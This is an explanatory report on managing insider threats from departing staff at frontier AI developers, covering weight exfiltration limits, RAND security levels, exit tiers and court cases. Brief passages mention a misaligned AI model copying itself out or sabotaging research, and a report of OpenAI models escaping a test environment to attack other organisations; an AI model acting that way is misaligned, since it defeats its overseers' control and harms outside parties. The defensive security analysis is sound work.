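# Managing insider threats from former staff at frontier AI developers

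## What former staff can still reach, hold and know

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People regularly leave these companies when they resign, lose their jobs or reach the end of a contract. Most leavers probably take nothing and harm nobody, though the evidence for this is limited. Security specialists still include them when assessing insider threat, the risk that someone will harm an organisation, deliberately or accidentally, through access or knowledge gained from working there. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) includes former employees and contractors among the possible sources, and lists accidental disclosure alongside theft, sabotage and espionage.

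*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access to behave in potentially harmful ways. Former staff fit this definition awkwardly because their legitimate access is supposed to have ended, so it helps to ask what they still have.

### Access, copies and knowledge

Former staff can keep three things that each need a different remedy: access that nobody closed, copies they have already taken, and what they know.

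Access depends on credentials, meaning anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or badge. Apple's July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and two former Apple employees contains an unusually detailed account of someone keeping access after leaving, although no court has tested it. According to PPC Land, Apple alleges that an engineer named Liu left the company on 22 January 2026, ignored a request for an exit interview and kept at least one company laptop. Some weeks later he allegedly found that a flaw in Apple's authentication still let him into its network storage. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he wrote to a former colleague, as quoted in JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). Apple says he then downloaded dozens of files, and that one collection ran to more than 1,000 pages.

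A company can remedy leftover access by disabling the account, cancelling the token or collecting the laptop. This is the most complete of the remedies, since a revoked credential is useless to whoever holds it. But a company can only revoke access it knows about, and Apple says it did not know about this route.

Revoking a former employee's access does not remove files already saved to a personal account. In October 2026, OpenAI alleged that a former employee had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). Apple denies the allegation and says its own review found no supporting evidence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). A developer can sometimes recover copies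 by asking for them or going to court, but it can rarely prove that it has recovered them all, because a file can be copied any number of times without leaving a trace on the original.

Former staff cannot hand back what they know. The other former employee in Apple's suit, Tan, spent 24 years at the company and became a vice president of product design. Apple alleges, among other things, that he used its internal project names when interviewing Apple employees for jobs at OpenAI, which he could do from memory, without any files. The law also gives people considerable freedom to use what they know at a rival. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of Apple's staff is not illegal in California, but that taking confidential documents and using them would be a problem for OpenAI.

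A developer cannot erase what a leaver knows, which leaves it two options. It can make the knowledge out of date by fixing the flaw or changing the plan the leaver knew about. Or it can bind the leaver legally through a confidentiality agreement or trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

In practice the categories overlap. Fortune (2026) reported that Liu allegedly left with a MacBook, a friend inside Apple who kept sharing information, and knowledge of the software bug. If the complaint is right, he used the bug to get access and then made copies. An AI developer that had wiped his laptop and closed his account on his last day would still have been vulnerable through the bug.

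### What there is to expose

**Model weights** are the numbers that a model learns in training and that make it work. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers. RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation in its 2024 report on securing them, and warned that a thief would have a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that once the weights are outside the developer's control, adversaries can remove the safety measures through further training, use the model for their own AI research, or misuse it at scale without any of the developer's safeguards.

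The weights of a developer's internal models may also be more dangerous than those of any model on sale. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic was using an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model, and that staff at frontier companies may work with "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safety filters. However, people can't memorize weights. The risk is that former staff still have access or a copy, and a developer can reduce it by keeping the weights on a small number of guarded servers.

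**Algorithmic secrets** are unpublished methods for training or running models, and former staff can often take them in memory alone. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the weights report, describes secrets ranging from a tuning trick someone could explain in a few sentences to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. A secret's importance does not depend on its size. The paper's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

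"Algorithmic progress in language models" reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that average, a leaked method that halves the computing power a rival needs is worth about eight months of the whole field's progress. Unlike stolen weights, which provide one working model immediately, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. To benefit from it, the thief needs the chips, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them.

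Such secrets also lose their value once the field overtakes them or someone else discovers them independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time this takes a method's "shelf life" and put it at anything from weeks to years. Much of the risk from short-lived secrets therefore passes without the developer having to act.

**Safety plans** cover how a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, what it monitors, who can halt a release and what happens in an emergency. A fair amount of this is already public. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with redactions where necessary. The risk from former staff lies in what is redacted. Delaney and colleagues warn that a description of a company's defences against insiders could serve as a roadmap for a malicious one, and recommend that developers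 send it to regulators in a confidential annex. A former employee who helped build those defences already knows how they work. Disclosure may also serve the public interest if a plan is dangerously inadequate, and whistleblower law protects some disclosures of that kind.

**Internal vulnerabilities** are flaws that the developer or a member of staff has noticed but nobody has fixed. Some are ordinary security holes, which could let an attacker steal any of the things above. Others are weaknesses in the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, a cyberattack or a weapon. Disclosing one of these weaknesses could let people with no connection to the company misuse a public model. The danger lasts until the flaw is fixed, so vulnerabilities are the clearest case where a developer can itself make a leaver's knowledge out of date.

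### Why people take things, and who wants them to

A review of research on intellectual property theft, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, found that about 65% of the thieves had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company when they took the material. Outsiders who wanted the data had recruited about 20%, and 25% gave what they stole to a foreign company or country. These groups overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. In the most common case, someone with a new job takes their work along to be useful there or to make money from it.

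Grievance often goes with it. Eric Shaw, who co-wrote the review, told the magazine that such people are often disgruntled and tend to leave in unhappy circumstances. Ideology is harder to find in these numbers, but it is easy to imagine at an AI developer, where someone may believe that model weights belong to everyone or that the company must be stopped.

An insider's motive can also come from an outside party. Martin and Mercer place insiders on a scale from self-directed to manipulated, directed or coerced, and they judge that the greatest potential for harm lies with those whom a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs. State interest was common enough that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (2013), whose CERT programme collects insider cases, devoted a separate study to people who stole intellectual property for a foreign entity. Martin and Mercer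 add that most known insiders turned after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Vetting at hiring therefore cannot catch most cases.

People can also leak secrets without intending to, by saying too much in a conference talk or talking about work at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated human intelligence-gathering and weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible routes to algorithmic secrets for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states.

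Former staff are a possible source of risk, but they are also targets, because outsiders may coerce them, recruit them or exploit their careless talk. They keep much of the knowledge that made them worth approaching, but no longer have the security team to which they might have reported an approach. If a developer treats them purely as suspects, they have little reason to call when a stranger offers an unusually high consulting fee. Carnegie Mellon University similarly describes the goodwill of staff in general as essential to keeping intentional insider risk low.

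### How far the evidence goes

Research on insiders provides fairly good evidence that theft by leavers clusters around their departure. The Software Engineering Institute (2012) found that many insiders who stole intellectual property did so within 30 days of their termination. Dawn Cappelli, then of CERT, told Silicon UK that most steal as they are leaving, typically at work, during normal hours and with access they are authorised to have. Most recorded theft therefore happens before the last day, when there is no leftover access to revoke.

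SecurityWeek, however, attributed to Cappelli the view that malicious insiders mostly prepare an attack while still employed and launch it after they leave. The two remarks most likely concern different offences. Someone can plant sabotage in advance and trigger it later, while a thief does best to copy files before losing access. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to treat the 30-day window as a fixed rule.

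The samples are also small and old. Detailed modelling by the Software Engineering Institute (2011) drew on 48 cases of intellectual property theft, and none of this work looked at frontier AI developers, which barely existed at the time. A more serious problem is that these studies start with known thieves, so they can show when thieves steal but not what share of leavers are thieves or how to identify one in advance. For example, 65% of thieves had a new job lined up, but so do many honest people who resign. The review also found that a large share of thieves had signed intellectual property agreements, but nearly everybody in technical jobs signs one.

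Apple's lawsuit gives a very rough idea of what proportion of leavers take information with them. OpenAI has hired 400 former Apple staff, according to a PPC Land headline. In August 2026 Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 of them, besides the two original defendants, had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. That makes 13 in 400, or about 3%. This is an accuser's count, it could rise, and it comes from consumer hardware. Still, Apple has every incentive to look hard, and it has publicly accused only a small minority of the people who left. This suggests that most leavers take nothing, though no study appears to have measured it directly.

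Public cases at AI developers are few, and as of early December 2026 none appears to show a former employee stealing a frontier model's weights. The best-known prosecution, of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, concerned files about chips and data-centre systems that he copied while he worked there. In the most recent case, OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* later described him as a former employee and reported that a court had ordered him held. The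 allegations are unproven and concern what he did while employed.

The lack of a public case of former staff stealing model weights may mean that none has happened, since weights are hard to carry off. But thefts could also have gone unnoticed, been settled quietly or led to sealed court cases, and developers have few trusted channels for telling each other about incidents, let alone the public. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. Better information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states.

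## Working out what departing staff know and making it less useful

A developer can't tell in advance which departing staff will cause trouble, but it can find out fairly well what each of them knows that could be misused. What someone knows is therefore a better guide than suspicion to how much care their departure needs. Relying on it is also fairer, because two people who did the same job are treated the same even if one of them criticised management.

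### Listing what one person knows

A list of what a departing employee knows should cover the systems they can reach, the projects they worked on, the secrets they learned and the vulnerabilities they know about. No single record holds all of this. Permissions show what someone could open, but access logs are needed to find out what they actually opened. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights treats permission records as a fairly basic measure, included from the second-lowest of its five security levels upwards. At those levels, the security team tracks which people, devices and roles can reach which resources, and removes permissions that are no longer needed.

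It is harder to trace which vulnerabilities a leaver knows about. RAND's next security level adds a risk register, a log of known security risks, which a developer can search for anything the leaver reported, worked on or discussed. But staff also learn a lot in conversation that is never logged, so the leaver's manager has to fill in the rest, ideally with the leaver's help. Someone leaving on good terms may well mention that a shared password needs changing.

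The job is quicker if the developer has already sorted its assets by sensitivity. In a forum comment, luiscosio, who works on security standards for frontier AI, described a scheme called SenL ("sensitivity level"). It labels assets such as weights, training data, test sets and deployment settings, and ties each label to rules about who can open the asset, what the system logs and when two people must approve an action. With labels like these, a developer could generate much of a leaver's list automatically.

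The finished list is a short guide to the company's worst weaknesses, so very few people should see it.

### Ranking the departure

To turn the list into a tier, the developer has to judge how much damage the worst item could do in the wrong hands and how long it will stay useful if the developer does nothing. The tier should be based on the worst item because an average that included many harmless project names would hide one serious flaw.

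Three tiers of exit process are probably enough. A standard exit follows the ordinary checklist. A raised exit adds a review of what the person knows, with a named owner and a deadline for each fix needed. In a full exit, someone from the security team also oversees the departure, reviews the person's recent access and reduces their permissions as soon as they give notice.

Here is how a developer might rank four invented leavers:

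| Leaver | What they could do harm with | What the developer does about it | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights engineer | Access to servers that hold the weights; knowledge of the storage layout, shared keys and alarms | Ends direct access to weights at notice; checks recent transfers; changes shared keys; fixes flaws the engineer knew of | Full |
| Pretraining researcher | Unpublished training methods, mostly in memory; research notes | Works out which methods are still secret and for how long; stops sharing new results; goes over confidentiality duties | Full |
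| Safety evaluator | Ways around a model's safeguards; private test questions; perhaps access to models without safety filters | Gives every open finding an owner and a date; replaces private tests; explains how to keep reporting concerns | Raised, or full while a serious flaw stays open |
| Recruiter | Names, pay, who works on what and who is unhappy | Follows the ordinary checklist; checks for bulk exports of staff records | Standard |

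Most of the work on the engineer's exit happens during the notice period, when they could still copy something. The researcher's exit takes extra care in discussing confidentiality and in keeping new results out of their reach. The evaluator's tier can drop after their last day, as fixes go live. Even the recruiter's knowledge could help an outsider choose which employees to approach.

A job title is only a first guess at what a departing employee knows. A recruiter who sat in on calls during a security incident may belong a tier higher, and an engineer who changed teams two years ago may belong lower.

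### Moving a terabyte and moving a page

The engineer and the researcher need such different handling largely because what they could take differs in size. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer them in about 2.2 hours. If the developer limits transfers to 10 gigabytes a day, copying them takes 100 days, which gives the security team plenty of time to notice.

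That figure overstates the protection, though. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits per parameter, because models compressed that far still perform decently. This halves the time to 50 days. In some designs, part of the weights might also be dangerous without the rest, so RAND suggests assuming that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. The thief would then need 100 gigabytes and 10 days, which is less than a two-week notice period.

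A useful limit therefore has to be much tighter. One of RAND's examples is a server that accepts any code an authorised researcher uploads but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour, so extracting 100 gigabytes would take more than 28 years. RAND also suggests a looser limit of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. This only works if the developer also limits the number of approved researchers. One person would need about eight years to collect 100 gigabytes, but 50 people working together, or one attacker who controlled 50 accounts, would need two months. For a one-terabyte model, 50 full quotas would also far exceed RAND's suggested ceiling of 1% of the weights per year.

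Neither kind of limit does much to protect ideas. A page of text is roughly 3 kilobytes and would pass through the 400-kilobyte server in under half a minute, and a researcher who remembers the page doesn't need the server. RAND studied weights first partly because a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer" and many more people need to know it. In its 2026 sequel, RAND still judged algorithmic secrets harder to protect than weights, though it thought developers could take practical steps to reduce the risk substantially.

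### How many people should have access

In an interview, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 report, argued for limiting how many employees can read the full weights (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Suppose 50 employees have this access and a chief executive is 98% confident that each of them won't leak the weights. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

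The answer depends heavily on the 98% figure, which is an illustration not based on data. At 99.9% confidence in each person, the chance of a leak among 50 people falls to about 5%. The true figure may be well above 98%, given that no theft of weights by former staff has come to light. But a shorter list lowers the risk at any level of confidence below 100%. On Nevo's assumption, cutting the list from 50 people to 20 reduces the risk from 64% to 33%.

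If a fifth of a 50-person group leaves and is replaced each year, then after five years 100 people will have held access, and half of them will have left. Those 50 should no longer have access, but they will still know how the storage works.

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and turned their advice into five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a system can withstand and includes the measures of the levels below it.

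| Level | Attackers a system at this level should stop | Examples of its rules on access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Each role gets the least access it needs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; the whole relevant development team may have access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees | Caps on headcount; two people approve changes to sensitive code |
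| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; the developer occasionally tests employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights outside production sit on an isolated network; everyone's physical access is supervised |

SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system that stops at SL2. RAND's example limits for SL3 allow 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an output-limited server, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Everybody else uses the model through an interface that accepts and returns text, or through a few functions that the security team has checked. All permissions are temporary, so access eventually lapses even if a manager forgets to cancel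 it.

The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The figures of 100, 50 and 20 are best read as an informed compromise. RAND presents the levels as a rough guide and says they are not a compliance standard.

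### What later work has added

*Securing AI Model Weights* said that nobody could yet reach SL5, and it deliberately left out the protection of ideas. Work in 2026 has started to address both of these large gaps.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top security level. Its June revision contains 43 controls and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staffing because those take years to arrange. Its *Security architecture* chapter calls for a physical limit on bandwidth around the weights that holds even if every other measure fails, including when the failure is caused by someone who knew all those measures. The *Threat model* chapter extends protection to research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models. It also treats a misaligned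 AI model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out.

To address the second gap, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five "insight security levels" for algorithmic secrets, matching the five for model weights. They leave each developer to decide which insights deserve protection.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted from the rest of the machine even while the processor is using it, fourth in importance among AI security priorities. A tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. Government-supported background checks for staff with sensitive access were among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of them work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. The two hardware projects are still relevant here because both would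 let staff use a model without being able to read its weights, leaving less for anyone to take.

Developers' progress is less clear. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which appeared after April 2026, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, but it also describes a reported breach that April in which a contractor's access let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varies across the industry and that some developers have made no public security commitments. It would be unwise to assume that a given developer can already stop a determined insider.

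### Making old knowledge go stale

**Changing secrets** is the easiest way to make a leaver's knowledge useless. Closing the person's own accounts does not change the secrets they shared with others, such as shared passwords, encryption keys, private test questions and the hidden text that some developers place in front of a user's prompt. RAND recommends changing that hidden text occasionally, and whenever it leaks. A developer could also bring the next change forward when someone who knows the text leaves. If shared secrets already change on a regular schedule, most departures need no special effort.

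Some secrets lose their value completely once the wrong person knows them. A honeypot is a decoy, for example a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it. RAND advises keeping the details from most employees, and a developer should move any decoy that a leaver helped set up. (Many of RAND's experts considered honeypots ineffective in any case.)

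**Fixing known vulnerabilities** takes more work. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an emergency effort that mobilised more than 250 people across more than 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI used AI agents to list its systems, reproduce suspected flaws and write patches. Finding the right team to make each repair was also difficult, and OpenAI had to put its ownership records into a form the agents could use.

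OpenAI found that some fixes its engineers had merged into the code were not running on its machines. A leaver's knowledge of a flaw stays useful until the fix is running. The developer should therefore retest the live system before removing a flaw from the list of those the leaver knows about, because a closed ticket is weak evidence that the fix is running.

Two weeks is a demanding but not absurd deadline for this. At SL3, RAND expects developers to install critical security updates on production systems within seven days. Writing a fix can take much longer than installing one, and fixing a weakness in how a model responds to certain prompts may require retraining. Until the fix is ready, the developer can watch for those prompts and block them.

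Staff who have already warned about a security flaw deserve particular attention, mostly because the company has had the chance to act. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked other organisations. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. Anyone in that position knows about a flaw and knows that it hasn't been fixed. The company should fix it. Treating the person as a threat would punish behaviour the company needs and leave the flaw open for others to exploit.

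**Safeguards that survive disclosure** cover whatever the developer can't change in time. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. RAND applies a similar idea to testing at SL3, where outside testers receive the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials, then try to access the weights. The developer also maintains two independent layers of defence and tests each one as though the other had already failed.

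A developer could adapt this test for departures. After a full-tier exit, it could give the testers the leaver's list but not the credentials, and see how far they get. If they reach something important, the defence depended on the leaver keeping quiet.

### Compartmentalisation and the case of OpenAI

Developers can also limit what leavers know through compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their own work needs. It can't help with someone who has already resigned, but it means future leavers will know less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets. At their lower levels it resembles ordinary need-to-know practice, while the higher levels require isolated systems and facilities, and substantial restrictions on how researchers normally work.

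A Reuters investigation from November 2026 describes OpenAI as having done rather little of this. Five people familiar with the company's practices said staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could access the code could also see details of many other projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. It had previously kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

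For years, the monorepo's density and complexity may have put off some would-be thieves. AI agents can now sift through that amount of material, so an employee no longer has to know where to look. The engineer whom prosecutors charged over the hidden recorder at OpenAI allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel. A developer that gives its staff such tools needs to ensure that an agent can open only what its user is allowed to open, or staff could use the agent to get around every compartment. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission systems for AI agents third in importance among their priorities.

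Outsiders have shown how much a single repository can expose. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers at the security startup Hacktron got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to its internal monorepo in less than 72 hours. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they took over employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one employee's coding environment to get in. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. A former employee who remembered how the systems fitted together might have needed less time.

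OpenAI disputes that it neglected security. It told Reuters that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It also said that it has restricted access to sensitive work, that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor critical details of its models. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), three sources told Reuters that researchers' changes to internal testing tools had not always gone through regular security reviews. OpenAI says it now carries out such reviews periodically. Radar Digital also points out that the accounts don't show that any of these weaknesses caused a leak.

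The sources' accounts and OpenAI's are largely compatible, because the sources mostly describe how widely staff could see code and research, while OpenAI's reply concerns weights and its most sensitive work. If OpenAI is right, staff were mainly exposed to project details and ideas of moderate sensitivity. Later restrictions don't change what people who had already left remember of those details and ideas.

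OpenAI has put considerable resources into catching up. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who recently took charge of securing its internal systems, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November the company said it would bring outside researchers into a new security sprint, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports.

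### What it costs to know less

Plumb notes that keeping code in a single repository makes it easier to work across a codebase and makes coding agents more useful. AsiaOne quotes Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, as writing that AI leaders facing intense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

*Implications of the AI security gap* lists what researchers lose under tight security. They have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and miss many results from other teams that would have helped them. Constant security checks also make the work less enjoyable. Safety research can suffer in particular, because studying a model's inner workings often means exporting large amounts of data about it. RAND acknowledges a similar problem with popular debugging and interpretability software, which fails the SL3 rules because it gives full access to the weights.

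Secrecy also has drawbacks outside the company. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that developers should withhold some findings, such as those that could help people do harm, but argues that they need better ways to separate these from results they are merely hoarding. Compartments also leave fewer employees able to notice that a project is dangerous. A developer that restricts access to its safety evaluations to protect them from leavers may leave nobody outside the team able to judge whether the evaluations are any good.

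None of this measures how much slower a compartmentalised developer would be, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures expected to do the most harm to productivity and culture. But the harm clearly differs by asset. Most people who use a model never need to read its weights, so a developer can severely restrict access to them with little effect on most staff. The people who can fix known vulnerabilities need to be told about them, as do those responsible for checking that they are fixed. Restricting research ideas does the most harm, because ideas improve when people share them.

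It therefore seems sensible to compartmentalise only a few ideas, chosen for how much they would help a rival and how long they are likely to stay secret. A method that other laboratories will probably find within a few months hardly justifies separating two teams that could help each other. A method that might keep its value for years could justify a separate repository, a short list of readers and a full-tier exit for anyone on that list.

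## Detecting copying before the last day

However strictly a developer limits access, some staff need the sensitive files for their work. When one of them starts copying files, the first few copies look much like normal activity, so it helps to know when people tend to do this.

### When people copy

Most of the research on timing comes from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Its researchers read court records, investigators' files and press reports, sometimes interview people involved, and code each case for what the insider took, how and when. For their 2011 model of 48 intellectual property thefts, they identified sequences of events the cases had in common.

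Research on insider theft describes two types of thief. The "Entitled Independent" acts mostly alone, feels ownership of the work they did, and takes it to a new job. The "Ambitious Leader" wants something bigger, such as a whole product, and recruits colleagues to collect the parts that one person can't reach.

CERT describes only loosely how many insiders acted within a month of leaving. Its 2012 report says "many" and Dawn Cappelli said "most", so it seems reasonable to assume somewhat more than half. The report recommends extra monitoring during an employee's last 30 days of work. If the employee gives two weeks' notice, more than half of that period has passed before the company knows they are leaving.

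Thefts may also be less concentrated in the last month than they appear, because the sample contains only people who were caught. Suppose half of all thefts happen in the last month and half earlier. If companies catch 80% of the late thefts, because that is when they look, and 20% of the early ones, then 80% of the known cases will fall in the last month. CERT's finding is therefore good evidence that the last month matters, but much weaker evidence that the earlier months are safe.

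Newer data suggest the same pattern but have similar problems. The security company Cyberhaven monitored about 1.4 million workers and reported in 2022 that people were roughly 80% more likely than usual to move sensitive data out of their company in the two weeks before they gave notice. Cyberhaven sells software that detects such transfers, and many of those it counts may be harmless. xAI's accusation that its engineer Xuechen Li copied files days before resigning in 2025 also fits the pattern.

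### Linwei Ding at Google

In the best-documented AI case, the copying ended about eight months before the employee resigned. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He resigned in late December 2023.

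The pages described how Google builds and runs the data centres that train large AI models, including its custom Tensor Processing Unit chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card called SmartNIC, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. When the U.S. Department of Justice first charged Ding in March 2024, it put the total at more than 500 files. Prosecutors alleged in that indictment that he pasted material into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. A filter that looks for exact copies of confidential files would probably have missed them.

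Ding was also working for two technology companies in China. By June 2022, soon after the uploads began, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of the first. By early 2023 he was founding the second and serving as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late in 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai.

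Going by the 2024 indictment, Google seems to have discovered Ding's copying in two steps. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed him uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. At the end of the month, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on days when he was in China, making it look as if he was at work in the United States.

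The signed statement achieved little. Trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would have been after he signed.

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but a company that compartmentalised its documents could answer that argument more easily. At the time of the verdict, Ding faced up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

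The uploads were the earliest sign Google could have acted on. They began about 19 months before he resigned, and Google evidently kept records of them, because it found them later. They may have been hard to notice because traffic from Google's offices to its own cloud service is normal. But a check that distinguished personal accounts from company ones might have flagged them in 2022. The use of his badge in California was also a good signal, because he couldn't have been there while working from China. It came too late to prevent most of the copying, but it could have exposed him a few weeks sooner.

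A review of Ding's last 30 or 90 days could have caught his December 2023 uploads, but it would have missed everything he uploaded between May 2022 and April 2023.

### Photographs of screens

Even a timely alert may not resolve the problem. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali. The claims that follow are allegations, and all three are presumed innocent.

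In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, prosecutors say that Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform. The secrets concerned processor security and cryptography, among other technologies. Google's systems detected her activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She signed an affidavit stating that she had shared nothing confidential outside the company. She and her husband then allegedly looked up how to delete messages and how long a phone provider keeps them.

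Prosecutors say the couple still had Google's files on personal devices and spent months photographing hundreds of screens of confidential material from Google and from Khosravi's employer. The night before they flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work computer.

If this is right, Google's detection and revocation both worked, but neither could recover the copies already outside the company. The later photographs of the husband's screen were a problem for a different company, whose transfer logs would not have recorded them. At best, its security team might have noticed his account being used late at night to open documents he had no obvious reason to read.

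### The recorder at OpenAI

A hidden recorder is another way to copy information without moving a file. OpenAI staff found one behind a television on 30 September 2026. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined the company in July 2025, was charged over it, and prosecutors say he planted it around 28 September. A second device was allegedly found in an unattended bag on 5 October, according to Constantin (2026) in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the first device and identify who had planted it. A hidden camera filmed Alfozan allegedly checking on the device. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

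Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan through 2025 and 2026, told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and repeatedly tried to recruit him. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He also had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

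His lawyers say he bought the ticket more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend about two months of paternity leave there with his wife and newborn son (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). Prosecutors say a Saudi military official rebooked his wife's flight after the arrest. The defence says the official is her brother-in-law, according to *OpenAI conference room bugging case* (ifeng Tech, 2026), a Chinese report that cites the Wall Street Journal.

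Alfozan faces one count of intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and his trial is set for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

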